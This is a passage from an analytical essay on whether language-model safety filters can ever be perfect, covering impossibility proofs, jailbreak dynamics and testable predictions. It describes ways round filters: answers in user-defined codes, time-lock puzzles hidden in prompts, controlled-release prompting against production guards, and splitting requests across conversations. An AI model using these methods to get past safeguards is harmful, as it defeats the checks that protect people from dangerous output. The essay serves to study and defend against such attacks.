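Several researchers have tried to prove that filters can't be perfect. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with filters that judge a program by what it will do. Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory.

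Amer and colleagues give a more exact version. If a model can produce every finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide for every text whether it breaks the rules. Otherwise, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts. But these errors can still be very rare in practice. For any fixed pattern of use, a finite list of texts covers nearly everything the model will produce. A filter that passes only the permitted texts on the list never lets a forbidden one through, and making the list longer can make wrongly blocked texts as rare as desired. Real models also limit the length of their replies, so a perfect filter exists for each in principle, though possibly nobody knows how to build it.

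Another argument by Glukhov and colleagues does cover replies of limited length. If a model can put its answer into any reversible code that the user describes, and the filter doesn't know the code, then any harmless-looking reply could be a dangerous answer in disguise. A filter meant to stop coded answers must therefore block every reply or none. The argument assumes that the model always follows the code correctly. Models in 2023 often made mistakes, but a model that can run programs comes closer to meeting this assumption, so the attack becomes more practical as models improve.

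The best response is to let the filter read the prompt as well as the model's reply, since the user may have described the code in the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't apply to filters that read both. Anthropic's newer classifier works this way.

An attacker can also ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. A filter that sees one conversation at a time can't detect this, so Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, with limits on access and monitoring of users as well as filters. But the attacker has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together, and someone who knows that may need little help.

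Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* on computing time. They use time-lock puzzles, which are coded messages that are quick to write but take a long, fixed amount of computation to open. They construct a model that finds such puzzles hidden in ordinary-looking prompts, opens them and follows the instructions inside. If time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

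Ball and colleagues concede that this model is contrived. However, *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that attackers can exploit the same gap between a light filter and a stronger model in unmodified commercial systems. A more powerful filter narrows the gap, and a model's own refusals don't have it, because the model has already done the computation. Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters that read replies and have more computing time than the model, but they construct both the model and the definition of harm to suit the proof.

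Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no finite set of safeguards can stop all jailbreaks. The proof doesn't support this conclusion, because it shows only that a checker can't prove certain true statements about the length of the shortest program that could produce a given prompt. Those statements don't concern whether the prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about it. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep adding newly found attacks to the rules, doesn't depend on the theorem.

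These theorems concern whether errors exist, not how often attackers find them or whether that rate changes over time, so a contest can settle even if the filter always makes some mistakes.

### Reasons to expect better or worse than filters achieved

Developers of language models have some advantages that spam filter makers lacked. A model can consider what a request is for, while most spam filters only counted words and other surface features. Training on some attacks has improved resistance to others, both in the small co-training experiments and in GPT-5.6. A developer that runs its own service sees every prompt and reply, and can search for attacks before a release instead of waiting for victims to report them. Wallace and colleagues hope for a self-reinforcing process in which each stronger defender helps train a better attacker, which then helps train a better defender.

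That process depends on the developer's attacker finding the kinds of jailbreak that outsiders will find. Outsiders can use capable models too, and they need only one method that the developer missed. They also get immediate feedback and don't need a bank or mail server to get a useful answer. For published weights, the outlook is clearly worse than it was for spam. Developers who host their models and frequently update filters and ban users could do better than spam filters at stopping amateurs, but probably not at stopping a patient expert who needs one answer.

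### Predictions and what would refute them

A defence that nobody updates should become noticeably weaker within months, as Piet and colleagues' frozen detector did. This prediction would be wrong if a model left unchanged for a year resisted new attacks as well at the end as at the start. Testers would have to collect new attacks every month, because replaying the original ones can't reveal this decline.

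If attackers always have the same number of tries, computing power and time, and train against the newest defender, their success rate should fall and then level off above zero. A rate that kept rising would count against this prediction, as would one that kept halving with every release without an increase in over-refusal. The tests need to be large, because even 3,000 independent tries without a success are compatible with a true rate of 0.1%.

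Old tactics should work again when developers stop training against them. A developer could test this by making two copies of a model and leaving one tactic out of one copy's later training. If both copies resisted the tactic equally well after several updates, the prediction would be wrong for that tactic. If the copy trained without the tactic lost its resistance but attackers never returned to the tactic, the defence would have weakened without causing a cycle.

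Keeping old attacks in the training data should stop most of them from working again. If a developer trained every release on its saved attacks and most defeated tactics still recovered, that would be evidence against this prediction. GPT-6.2 Astra stopped refusing some kinds of request, but that would count as evidence only if its training had included those kinds.

Attackers' success rate should settle at a level that depends on how much over-refusal the developer tolerates. Anthropic's change to Fable 5's biology safeguards offers a partial test. If the company only became more permissive, attackers with the same resources should now get dangerous answers more often. But Anthropic also rewrote the rules that its classifier follows, which may have reduced false positives without helping attackers. A cleaner test would change only the classifier's threshold and let attackers adapt to each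 setting. If their success rate stayed the same over a wide range of false positive rates, something other than tolerance would be determining that success rate.

When a model gains a new tool or type of input, the contest should restart, and attackers should succeed more often through the new route than through older ones until training catches up. Tests would refute this if attackers with equal resources did no better through the new route, even in its first months. GPT-5.6's weaker resistance to attacks through tools and outside content fits the prediction, but a single comparison can't show whether the gap will close.
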